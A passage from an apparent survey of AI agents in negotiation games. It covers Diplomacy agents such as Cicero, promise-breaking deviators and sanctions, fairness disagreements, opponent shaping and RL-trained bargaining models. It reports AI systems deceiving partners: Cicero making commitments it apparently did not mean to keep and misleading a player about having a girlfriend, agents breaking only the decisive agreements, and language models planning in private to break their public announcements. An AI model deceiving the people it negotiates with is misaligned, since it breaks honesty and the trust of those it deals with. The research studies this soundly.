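where Q(a) is the move's expected reward. Suppose that keeping a promise is worth 0.20 to the agent and breaking it 0.25, and that people in this position keep it 90% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the agent keeps it about 85% of the time. With λ = 0.01 it does so only 6% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 practically never. The penalty makes an agent more like people, which isn't the same as making it more trustworthy. Where people usually attack, a large λ makes the agent attack too.

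When the agent predicts what the other players will do, it draws their weight λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, which allows for both players who follow human habits closely and players who mostly pursue points. For its own move it uses 0.0001 on every turn except the first, so it concentrates on its own score.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents this way, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, which differed in the weights used in training. They tested these two agents, DORA, and BRBot against people. BRBot had learned the best response to a fixed imitation model. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The table ranks participants with at least five games by an Elo rating that adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the power they played.

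| Player | Rank among 43 | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 points | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 6 points | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 points | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 points | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 points | 50 |

The gap between DORA and the Diplodocus agents is large, but the top scores are close together. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. In games among programs, both Diplodocus agents beat BRBot easily, scoring 29% and 28% against its 18%. However, five of the eight opposing programs used the same planning method as Diplodocus, which probably helped it.

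Three experts also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with. They agreed on little else, with one calling Diplodocus-Low very strong and another calling it very weak. A recurring complaint was that Diplodocus-High kept pursuing its favourite alliance after the other player had declined. BRBot had the opposite fault of signalling friendship to everybody, and one expert pointed out that such signals give the other players no information.

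Diplodocus found new ideas even though it stayed close to human play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that it often played Germany, traditionally an army-based power, mainly as a naval one. An experienced player who borrowed some of its ideas still avoids the full opening because it depends so heavily on a single ally.

### Agreements that agents can break

Diplodocus could not make promises. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave agents a simple way to do so. They started with no-press agents that had first learned by imitating people and then improved through reinforcement learning. They stopped training these agents and added one of two protocols that let pairs of players make agreements.

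Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible agreement is peace for the coming turn, which takes effect if both players propose it. An agent simulates the turn with and without peace, and proposes peace if it raises the agent's estimated chance of winning. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, each agent can send every other player a contract that specifies every move the two of them will make. Each agent then chooses one of the contracts it has sent or received, and two players have an agreement only if they choose the same one.

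To find a contract that the other side might choose, an agent looks for the highest Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains over no deal. But in a game with seven players, "no deal" with one player may mean a deal with another. Suppose A and B each have a 14% chance of winning without any agreement. Contract X would raise these chances to 20% for A and 17% for B, and contract Y would raise both to 18%. X has the higher product (6 · 3 = 18, against 4 · 4 = 16). But if B could get 16% by dealing with C instead, the product falls to 6 · 1 = 6 for X and 4 · 2 = 8 for Y, so A should offer Y. The algorithm simulates such alternatives for every pair before it makes an offer.

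Kramár and colleagues first made agreements binding. Agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. They then allowed agents to break agreements. A "Simple Deviator" accepts agreements and ignores them. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the agreement, uses this to predict the partner's move, and looks for the best response. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements, and even Simple Deviators did significantly better than those agents.

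### What punishment achieves and what it costs

The researchers tried two defences. "Binary Negotiators" refuse all further agreements with a player who has broken one. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, though deviators could still come out ahead when there were few Binary Negotiators in the game. "Sanctioning Agents" go further. For the rest of the game they choose moves that maximise

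V_i − α · V_j,

where V_i is the agent's own estimated chance of winning, V_j is the deviator's, and α is 1. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than they did.

Under this formula, punishing a deviator can lower the agent's own chance of winning. Suppose one move gives both the agent and the deviator a 20% chance of winning, while another gives the agent 17% and the deviator 10%. The Sanctioning Agent chooses the second move because it puts the agent 7 percentage points ahead of the deviator instead of level, even though its own chance falls by 3 points. The other players also benefit from a weaker deviator, but they don't have to reduce their own chances to get that benefit. Kramár and colleagues therefore describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only close to an equilibrium. Agents that continued to learn might stop punishing,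 or start breaking agreements themselves.

A deviator can also choose when to break an agreement. The "Learned Deviator" keeps every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a certain threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. Kramár and colleagues tuned both thresholds to maximize its win rate against six Sanctioning Agents.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
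|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Punishment thus reduced the gain from breaking agreements from a doubling or tripling of wins to less than 2%, even though the Learned Deviator still maximised its own chance of winning. The high share of kept agreements can overstate an agent's reliability, because an agent that keeps 998 agreements out of 1,000 breaks the two that decide games. Human players sometimes also keep most agreements and break the decisive ones.

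Breaches were easy to detect in this experiment because each contract defined exactly which moves it allowed. People who negotiate in ordinary language leave much more room for argument about what they promised.

### Cicero: tying words to moves

Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, plays the full game and negotiates in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined a planner of the Diplodocus type with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters that they had trained further on messages from about 40,000 human games. The link between the two is the "intent", a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is talking to. Cicero works in the following steps:

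1. It predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses its own best move, with a mild preference for moves that fit what it has said.
3. Among the moves its partner is likely to accept, it picks the one that is best for Cicero.
4. The language model writes a message that fits these two moves.
5. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would damage Cicero's position.

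Cicero repeats the calculation whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

To train the language model, the developers had to label millions of human messages with intents. Players lie and change their minds, so the moves they later made were unreliable labels. The developers instead trained a separate model to predict moves from dialogue, using only situations in which a lie detector classified the player as truthful, and used its predictions as labels. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of the language model's messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents.

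Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The other players didn't know they were playing with a program, and nobody exposed it during the games.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

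Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park and colleagues disagree. They found messages in which Cicero made commitments that, in their view, it never intended to keep, and others in which it broke agreements or told outright lies. Several of these messages come from one game, which Cicero won as France with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another case, Cicero led a human player to believe it had a girlfriend.

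Cicero's design shows how both accounts can be partly right. A message about the current turn normally matches Cicero's plan at the time it sends the message, but Cicero may change the plan a minute later, and nothing obliges it to tell its partner. Promises about later turns have an even weaker basis, because the intents for those turns come from a model that imitates people, while the planner decides only the current move. Small talk about a girlfriend isn't connected to any intent. The filters are also imperfect, and the one for messages that contradict the plan caught 65% of them in a test.

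Another filter estimates how each message would affect the value of Cicero's planned move and removes those that would lower it, such as a warning to a player Cicero is about to attack. Cicero can then talk pleasantly about something else, so calling it "honest" is generous even when everything works. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes a middle position on these grounds, accepting that the developers aimed for honesty but classifying Cicero as deceptive because of what its messages lead others to believe.

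Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero could mislead people, but measuring how often it did requires counts. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, organised 24 games in which two to four people played with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. This time the players knew that programs were taking part. They recorded their planned moves before each negotiation and marked the messages, sent or received, that they considered lies.

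A program translated each message into moves and compared them with the players' orders. It counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move and didn't make it, and a successful persuasion when a player made a suggested move they hadn't planned.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
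| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this count, Cicero broke its commitments about half as often as people did. The evidence is fairly weak, because only 51% of the commitments the program flagged as broken actually were, and the program cannot detect a false offer of alliance that mentions no particular move. The count also treats all breaches alike, but an agent can break very few promises and still profit from each breach, as the Learned Deviator showed. Nobody has reported how much Cicero gained from its breaches, which would be better evidence on the critics' charge than the number of breaches.

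The players had the opposite impression, suspecting a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages but only 7.1% of other people's. They were poor judges, however, and correctly identified just five of the lies people told one another. They also lied more to Cicero, marking 273 of their messages to it as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. As shares of the messages people sent to each kind of recipient, they are about 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller but still considerable difference.

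### Did talking help Cicero win?

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. It was clearly the stronger player, but its attempts at persuasion succeeded only half as often as people's attempts to persuade each other.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three could send messages and four were silent. The best form of communication brought an extra 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia brought an extra 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it chooses good moves, and that it hardly reacts to what others say.

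These games don't show that communication has little value in Diplomacy. Kramár and colleagues' agents gained a great deal from it when agreements were binding. Cicero's silent copies may have coordinated well because they all planned in the same way. A person, unlike a copy of Cicero, might also refuse to ally with a silent player. Still, Cicero's league results are better evidence of strong planning than of skilful negotiation. Its developers concede that it considered only the current turn, not how its messages would affect a relationship over the whole game.

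### Language models without special training

Cicero needed a planner and thousands of human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in text clearly enough for ordinary language models to play the full game without extra training. A model with 24 billion parameters could reliably complete matches. Larger models played best, though the smaller ones played adequately.

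Negotiation doesn't always help such models. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, a strong planner, ended with far fewer supply centres when players could talk than when they couldn't. DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant drop. The models' messages nearly always matched their stated objectives, but the models rarely changed strategy after a betrayal. Against a player like the Learned Deviator, they would therefore lack the defence that worked best in Kramár and colleagues' experiment.

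Some models betray others. Every's *would your llm ever lie to you* describes a game in which OpenAI's o3 led a coalition against Germany, secretly protected Germany from elimination, and then won. The Claude models in these games tended to cooperate even when they needed deception to survive. These are anecdotes from a technology publication, and a single memorable game is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

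More systematic evidence comes from simpler games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine leading models announce a move and then choose one in six games, each played only once. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of the scenarios, and most did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. The researchers tested every possible combination of announcements, including ones that models might seldom make, so the figure doesn't predict how often models would break promises in Diplomacy.

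The charge that Cicero planned its betrayals in advance was hard to settle from its messages alone. In another experiment, the same research group addressed this question directly by asking three models for a private plan before each public announcement, over ten rounds of six different games (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *When Agents Lie*). In the conditions with the most deception, the models' private plans already contradicted more than 90% of the announcements they went on to break. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.

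The models also differed in whether they treated an announcement as a commitment or as cheap talk. When the two kinds played together, a gap in their payoffs opened in the first round and lasted through all ten. Punishment might not close such a gap, because a model that never treated its announcement as a promise may not recognise what its partner is punishing.

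## When two agents hold different ideas of a fair deal

Punishing a broken promise works only if both sides agree on what the promise was. A similar problem can arise even if neither side breaks promises. Two companies may each train an agent to cooperate but choose different standards of fairness, and each agent may then treat what the other considers a fair deal as an attempt to take too much. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*.

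### One cooperative outcome or several

Much of the research on cooperation between learning agents uses the prisoner's dilemma or similar games, in which each player always does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It is hard to get selfish players to cooperate in these games, but only one outcome counts as cooperation. Two companies could therefore train their agents separately and still expect them to aim for the same outcome.

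Stastny and colleagues contrast such games with bargaining problems, in which several efficient outcomes are equilibria and the players prefer different ones. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together. One gets 3 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, while the other gets 2 from Bach and 3 from Stravinsky. Both get nothing if they go to different concerts. Because the game is symmetric, they can toss a coin. Each then expects 2.5, and the total stays at 5. Every impartial welfare rule, meaning one that gives the same result if the players swap places, selects the coin toss.

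An asymmetric version is harder. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here impartial rules lead to different choices, as they did in the earlier example with four deals. Bach gives the higher total payoff (5 against 4), while Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player (2 against 1). A coin toss between the two concerts gives A 3 and B 1.5 on average, which has the highest Nash product (4.5, against 4 for either concert).

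Impartiality rules out some demands. If the two equilibria gave A and B payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), B might prefer the second, but it has a lower total, a wider gap and a lower minimum. No impartial rule would select it, so B would be selfish to insist on it. Normative disagreement concerns cases where each side can defend its choice on impartial grounds.

### How two cooperative agents end up with nothing

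Suppose A's company trains it to maximise the sum of the payoffs V_A + V_B, and B's company trains it to maximise

V_A + V_B − β · |V_A − V_B|,

which subtracts a penalty for inequality. With β = 1, Bach is worth 5 − 3 = 2 under B's rule and Stravinsky is worth 4. A therefore goes to Bach and B to Stravinsky, and both get zero. If they repeat the game and neither can change its rule, they get zero every time.

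Each rule happens to favour the agent that follows it, but selfishness isn't why the agents fail to meet. If the companies swapped rules, A would go to Stravinsky, which B prefers, B would go to Bach, which A prefers, and they would still miss each other.

Self-play would hide the problem. Two copies of A's program, one in each role, would always meet at Bach, and two copies of B's program would always meet at Stravinsky.

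### Self-play and cross-play scores

Stastny and colleagues compared two kinds of game. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, a version of the dilemma in which players collect coins on a grid, each have one cooperative outcome. The repeated concert game and a new coin game are asymmetric bargaining problems.

One of their two learning methods extends a program by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. It works as follows:

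1. The program trains a cooperative policy for both players that maximises a chosen welfare rule.
2. It also trains a punishment policy that keeps the other player's reward as low as possible.
3. During play, it compares what the other player gains from each move with what the cooperative move would have earned.
4. If the other player gains too much, the program punishes it for a while and then returns to cooperation.

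The researchers scored each pair of agents by whichever welfare rule rated the result higher, so meeting at Bach and meeting at Stravinsky both counted as complete successes. In the games with one cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents with the same rule were paired, and sharply when the paired agents had different rules.

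The new coin game shows how the conflict develops. Two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and it benefits one player more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin". The players get the highest combined reward by always collecting the cooperation coin. Under a rule that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged player can occasionally take a disagreement coin instead. The table gives the cross-play scores, where 1 is the best possible.

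| | B maximises the sum | B penalises inequality | B accepts both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximises the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| A penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A accepts both rules | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When A maximised the sum and B penalised inequality, the mismatch did severe harm (0.12), but when they swapped rules it did almost none (0.92). This is probably because the cooperation coin favours A. In the first case, B takes the extra coins that its rule allows, and A mistakes this for defection and punishes it. In the second, A would tolerate B taking extra coins, but B doesn't take them, so there is nothing to punish. Unlike in the concert game, then, a mismatch matters here mainly when each side follows the rule that favours it. Companies that choose their own rules are likely to end up in that situation.

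These are small games, and the agents knew each other's rewards exactly, which real negotiators don't. In the concert game, some agents trained on the sum settled on Stravinsky anyway, and the researchers discarded them. This made the two groups more distinct than they would be in practice.

### Accepting more than one rule

The last row and column of the table show the proposed remedy, which Stastny and colleagues call a norm-adaptive policy. The agent has a set of acceptable welfare rules instead of just one. It starts with one rule and watches the other player. If the other player's moves fit a different rule in the set, the agent draws a new rule at random. It punishes only moves that fit none of its rules.

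Agents score much higher when they check for disagreement before checking for defection. When A accepted both rules and B only penalised inequality, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91. When B accepted both and A only maximised the sum, it rose to 0.69. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common. Two flexible agents that each redraw a rule with equal probabilities after every mismatch waste one round on average before they agree.

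But flexibility has the drawback that an agent accepting either rule will end up following the inequality rule with a partner that accepts only that rule. The next table shows the average payoffs in the concert game once the agents have settled, assuming that two flexible agents settle on each concert equally often.

| | B accepts both rules | B accepts only the inequality rule |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts both rules | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
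| A accepts only the sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better with an inflexible agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is not. This is a game of chicken, like holding out until a deadline, except that the companies play it when they choose their agents' principles. An agent could also favour its preferred rule when it redraws, but it would then take longer to agree with a partner that favours the other rule.

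Stastny and colleagues argue that no policy can avoid this trade-off entirely. Suppose B's policy belongs to an equilibrium in which both go to Stravinsky. No policy of A's can then average more than 2 against it, or A would have a reason to leave that equilibrium. Likewise, if A's policy belongs to an equilibrium at Bach, B can't average more than 1 against it. When these two policies play each other, A therefore gets at most 2 and B at most 1. Compared with meeting at either concert, that is worse for one player and no better for the other. A policy that did better with such partners would no longer be part of an equilibrium, so someone could exploit it.

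### Taking the other side's learning into account

These agents follow rules that people wrote, but another approach, opponent shaping, lets selfish agents discover reciprocity for themselves. A shaping agent takes into account how its behaviour affects what its partner later learns to do, instead of treating the partner as part of the environment.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. An ordinary learner A changes its policy in whatever direction increases its reward against B's current policy. A LOLA learner instead tries to increase the reward it will get after B has taken its next learning step. If θ_A stands for the adjustable numbers in A's policy, LOLA changes them by

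δ · ∇_A V_A + δ · η · (∇_B V_A)ᵀ · ∇_A ∇_B V_B.

The symbols ∇_A and ∇_B measure the effects of small changes in A's and B's policies. The numbers δ and η set the sizes of A's and B's learning steps. The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much A would benefit from a change in B's policy by how far A can push B's learning towards that change.

Suppose each policy has a single adjustable number, and A is considering repaying B's generosity more reliably. For each unit of change, A would directly lose 1 point, but B's incentive to be generous would rise by 0.5. A gains 3 points for each unit of B's generosity. If B's learning rate η is 1, A's LOLA update is δ · (−1 + 3 · 0.5) = 0.5δ, so A becomes more reliable. An ordinary learner would count only the 1-point loss and become less reliable. If B learned half as fast, the LOLA update would be −0.25δ, so the LOLA learner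 would also become less reliable.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, and pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. Most of the LOLA learners learned to play tit-for-tat. In a separate test, a LOLA learner got −1.28 against an ordinary learner, which got −1.54. The LOLA learner exploited the ordinary learner to some extent, but the ordinary learner still did better than it would have against another ordinary learner.

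A more elaborate version of LOLA, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA, gained no advantage against a LOLA learner, and both did slightly worse than two LOLA learners paired with each other. This is encouraging, though the researchers did not test opponents that search more widely for weaknesses.

LOLA also requires access to the parameters of the other agent's policy, which a competitor is unlikely to share. In the Coin Game, where taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. When they had to estimate the other agent's policy from its behaviour, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that take every coin they can.

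### Advantage Alignment in a negotiation game

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) simplified opponent shaping in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* by assuming that the other player is more likely to choose a move the more it expects that move to earn. An agent can then influence the other player by changing what that player's moves earn, without simulating that player's next learning step. This leads to the formula described earlier, which multiplies the agent's past advantages by the other player's current advantage.

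The formula also covers moves that hurt the partner, which training discourages after interactions that went well for the agent and encourages after interactions that went badly. The agent therefore learns to retaliate as well as to reward. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update contains a similar product of advantages.

They tested the method on a simplified version of the item-dividing game that Cao and colleagues had used. The players know each other's values, make their demands at the same time and always receive something, so they cannot fail to reach a deal. A player that demands p_A units of an item worth v_A to it receives

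p_A · v_A / max(5, p_A + p_B).

Each item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. If the player that values an item more demands 5 units and the other demands none, they get 5 and 0. If both demand 5 units, they get 2.5 and 0.5. Suppose each player is the one that values the item more half the time. The average payoffs per item are then:

| | B leaves A the items A values more | B demands everything |
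|---|---|---|
| A leaves B the items B values more | 2.5, 2.5 | 1.25, 2.75 |
| A demands everything | 2.75, 1.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with PPO on their own reward learned to demand everything. Agents trained on the joint reward cooperated with one another, but selfish agents exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment also cooperated with one another, but did not let a greedy player exploit them.

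However, training was unstable, so Duque and colleagues could not use the final agents and instead saved the version from when rewards were highest. Their results show that the method can find a reciprocal policy, but a company could not rely on any particular training run to keep one.

### What ordinary training does to language models

Language models learn from human text and usually start out fairly cooperative, so they may need this help less. Piche and colleagues tested whether that cooperation lasts through training. They trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each against itself, with its own score as the reward. They used three games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves, the coin-dividing game described earlier, and a game of dividing hats, books and balls without messages.

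Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the greedy score and drifted down to it. In the two dividing games, the Qwen models improved briefly and then collapsed into greedy play, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to it. Rewarding each model for its own score was enough to make it uncooperative.

Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with Advantage Alignment. The table shows its average points per round in the game without messages, along with results for two simple programs. One, the generous program, takes only the items it values more and splits the rest equally. The other, the greedy program, always demands everything.

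| Pairing | Points for the agent named first | Points for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy programs | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Generous and greedy | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Advantage Alignment and generous | 134.0 | 102.7 |

The trained models lost almost nothing to the greedy program and earned about 86% of the maximum with each other. If the two training runs that ended in greedy behaviour earned 82.5, the other six averaged about 119, or 93% of the maximum. The models also took advantage of the generous program, which never punishes anyone.

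Besides using the formula, the researchers had the model practise against earlier versions of itself. Without this practice, its score in the game without messages fell to 82.7, almost the greedy level. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in either dividing game.

### Reciprocity does not settle the terms

These experiments are good evidence that shaping can make selfish learners reciprocate, but not that it can resolve a disagreement about fairness, because such disagreements can hardly arise in the dividing games. The players' positions are equal on average, so giving each item to whoever values it more produces both the highest total score and roughly equal individual scores.

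Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA, a shaping method, in games where agents could disagree about the terms of cooperation. Although LOLA has no welfare rule, pairs of agents that had trained together in the repeated concert game learned to meet, some at Bach and others at Stravinsky. When the researchers mixed agents from different pairs, many failed to meet, whereas the same test in the prisoner's dilemma produced cooperation every time. In the new coin game, LOLA mostly found fairly equal outcomes, so the agents had less to disagree about.

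Advantage Alignment should have the same limitation. Duque and colleagues prove that their method leaves an equilibrium unchanged. At an equilibrium, none of the moves the agents use is better or worse than expected, so every advantage is zero and the added term disappears. They present this as a strength, since training won't disturb a stable outcome. But in the concert game both concerts are equilibria, so the method would preserve whichever one the agents reached.

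The strength of the added term, β, can also affect the kind of cooperation agents learn. Duque and colleagues trained groups of seven agents to harvest apples from bushes that die if picked bare. With β = 1, each agent guarded a bush and drove the others away, while with β = 2, the agents moved around the bushes and left some apples on each. Both conventions preserve apples, but an agent that moves from bush to bush would probably come into conflict with one that guards its own.

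Piche and colleagues always paired trained models from the same run, so they did not check for such conflicts, and their scores for Advantage Alignment with itself are self-play scores. Duque and colleagues did pair separately trained agents, but in a game with one obvious way to cooperate.

Agents that keep learning after they meet might resolve the disagreement, but trying to shape each other's learning might make it worse. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to influence the other side's learning without adapting to its influence on them. A may try to teach B to go to Bach while B is trying to teach A to go to Stravinsky. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) calculates that in a game of chicken, both players get −100 if each acts as the leader and expects the other to follow. The paper proposes that agents search through a set of welfare rules while they learn,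 each keeping the one that has earned it the most. That could help agents find a workable rule, but they would have to learn together first, which competing companies may not allow.

### Agreed rules, coin tosses and mediators

The companies could instead agree on a welfare rule before deploying their agents. If they can't, Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might discuss the principles behind the rules. For example, both sides might accept that nobody can compare one party's utility with another's. That excludes the sum and the worse-off rule but leaves the Nash product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same share of the most it could get. In the concert game, both remaining rules lead to a fair coin, which has the highest Nash product and gives A 3 out of a possible 4 and B 1.5 out of a possible 2, or 75% each.

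Agreeing on one principle can therefore be enough, even if the parties never agree on a complete theory of fairness. But the two rules don't always lead to the same deal, and a party that can work out which rule favours it has a reason to argue for that rule. The parties would also have to reveal their preferences honestly.

Tossing a coin without any such discussion is not always neutral. Every impartial rule supports it in the symmetric game, but in the asymmetric game it is a third proposal alongside Bach and Stravinsky. An agent that maximises the sum prefers Bach, which gives a total of 5 against the coin's average of 4.5. An agent that cares about the worse-off player prefers Stravinsky, which gives that player 2 against the coin's average of 1.5. Both should still prefer the coin to getting nothing, so it is a sensible fallback, provided that both can see the same coin and will accept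 the result.

Taking turns gives the same averages as a coin flip, and people commonly do this when they repeat the symmetric game. Older language models did not reliably take turns. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 kept choosing one option instead of alternating. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended close to perfect coordination in the repeated game, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Much newer models may behave differently, but the gap between Claude and Llama suggests that a company should not assume another company's model will take turns.

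A mediator, such as a neutral program that chooses the concert for both sides, would remove the need for the agents to coordinate. Little evidence exists on how language models would use one. *CoopEval* (2026), which compares four kinds of cooperation mechanism, claims to be the first to implement mediation for such agents. It studies social dilemmas, not disputes over which of several fair deals to choose. A mediator also needs a welfare rule, so the companies would have to agree on which mediator to use.

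They may find that easier if they don't know which side they will be on. A company that expects to play each role half the time would average 2.5 at Bach, 2.25 with the coin and 2 at Stravinsky, so it should favour a mediator that maximises the sum. A company whose agent always plays B's role won't accept this argument, because that mediator would give it 1 each time instead of the 2 it could get at Stravinsky.

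## Language models trained to bargain

When two agents haggle only over the price of a single item, their joint surplus depends only on whether they make a deal. Suppose a buyer would pay at most $56 for a bottle of cologne and the seller would accept anything above $23. Any price in between creates a joint surplus of $33, and the price only determines how they divide it.

In 2026, three projects trained language models for this kind of bargaining. All three rewarded the agent for its own gain rather than for the joint surplus.

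### What untrained models get wrong

Language models can haggle in fluent English without getting good prices. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that untrained buyers often gave in within a few turns, told the seller the most they could pay, or went over their budget to get a deal. One test product was a cologne with a list price of $70, which cost the seller $23.24. The buyer had a budget of $56. An untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller refused, the buyer offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted, so the buyer gained nothing.

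*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models of 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's price limit was below the seller's, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side. Sellers made the mistake of accepting such a loss in up to 2.3% of these cases, depending on the model, and buyers in at most 0.4%.

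The buyer that conceded fastest also made fewer deals than the one that conceded most slowly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fastest, reached a deal in 86.4% of the negotiations where one was possible and got 24.3% of the surplus in its deals. OpenAI's o3, the slowest, reached a deal 98.0% of the time and got 47.2% of the surplus. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, far higher than the other models, but then conceded fastest. A high opening price seems to have done little harm as long as the seller was willing to lower it. With only five models, though, the effects of these tactics can't be separated from those of other differences between the models.

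### Rewarding a buyer for a low price

Liu and colleagues trained a buyer from Qwen3-30B, an openly available model with 30 billion parameters. A verifiable reward is one that a program can calculate by rule from the result, so nobody has to judge how good the conversation was. For a buyer with budget B, a seller with cost C and an agreed price P, the reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Buying at the seller's cost earns 1 and spending the whole budget earns 0. A negotiation without a deal also earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a reward of −1. For the cologne, a price of $30 would earn 26/32.76, or 0.79.

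When the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, the buyer should walk away. Any deal in these cases gets a penalty of −1, although Liu and colleagues describe the penalty as graded. The seller never accepts less than its cost, so the formula always gives −1 or lower, and the limit raises anything lower to −1.

The model practiced as the buyer against a fixed copy of itself, which played the seller. Each message contained private reasoning, a short text and a formal move, such as an offer of $30. The program removed the reasoning before passing the message on, and allowed at most six rounds. It also blocked any move by the seller below its cost, because the buyer might otherwise have learned to talk the seller into losses that a real seller would refuse. The seller could still settle for a dollar above its cost.

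### How GRPO works

The buyer learned by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. Where PPO judges a move against a predicted result, GRPO uses a comparison. It runs the same negotiation several times and gives run g the advantage

A_g = (R_g − m) / s,

where m is the average reward of the group and s its standard deviation.

Suppose four attempts to buy the cologne earn 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the advantages are roughly 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. Training makes the words of the first two attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely, and PPO's usual limit restricts the size of each change. Comparing attempts at the same negotiation helps because a reward of 0.4 may be excellent for one product and poor for another.

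The algorithm assigns the same advantage to every word in a negotiation, so it gives no extra credit to the message that brought the price down. The model also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt received the same reward.

In each iteration, the buyer made eight attempts at each of 64 products. Over 60 iterations that comes to about 31,000 negotiations.

### From naive offers to deadlock and back

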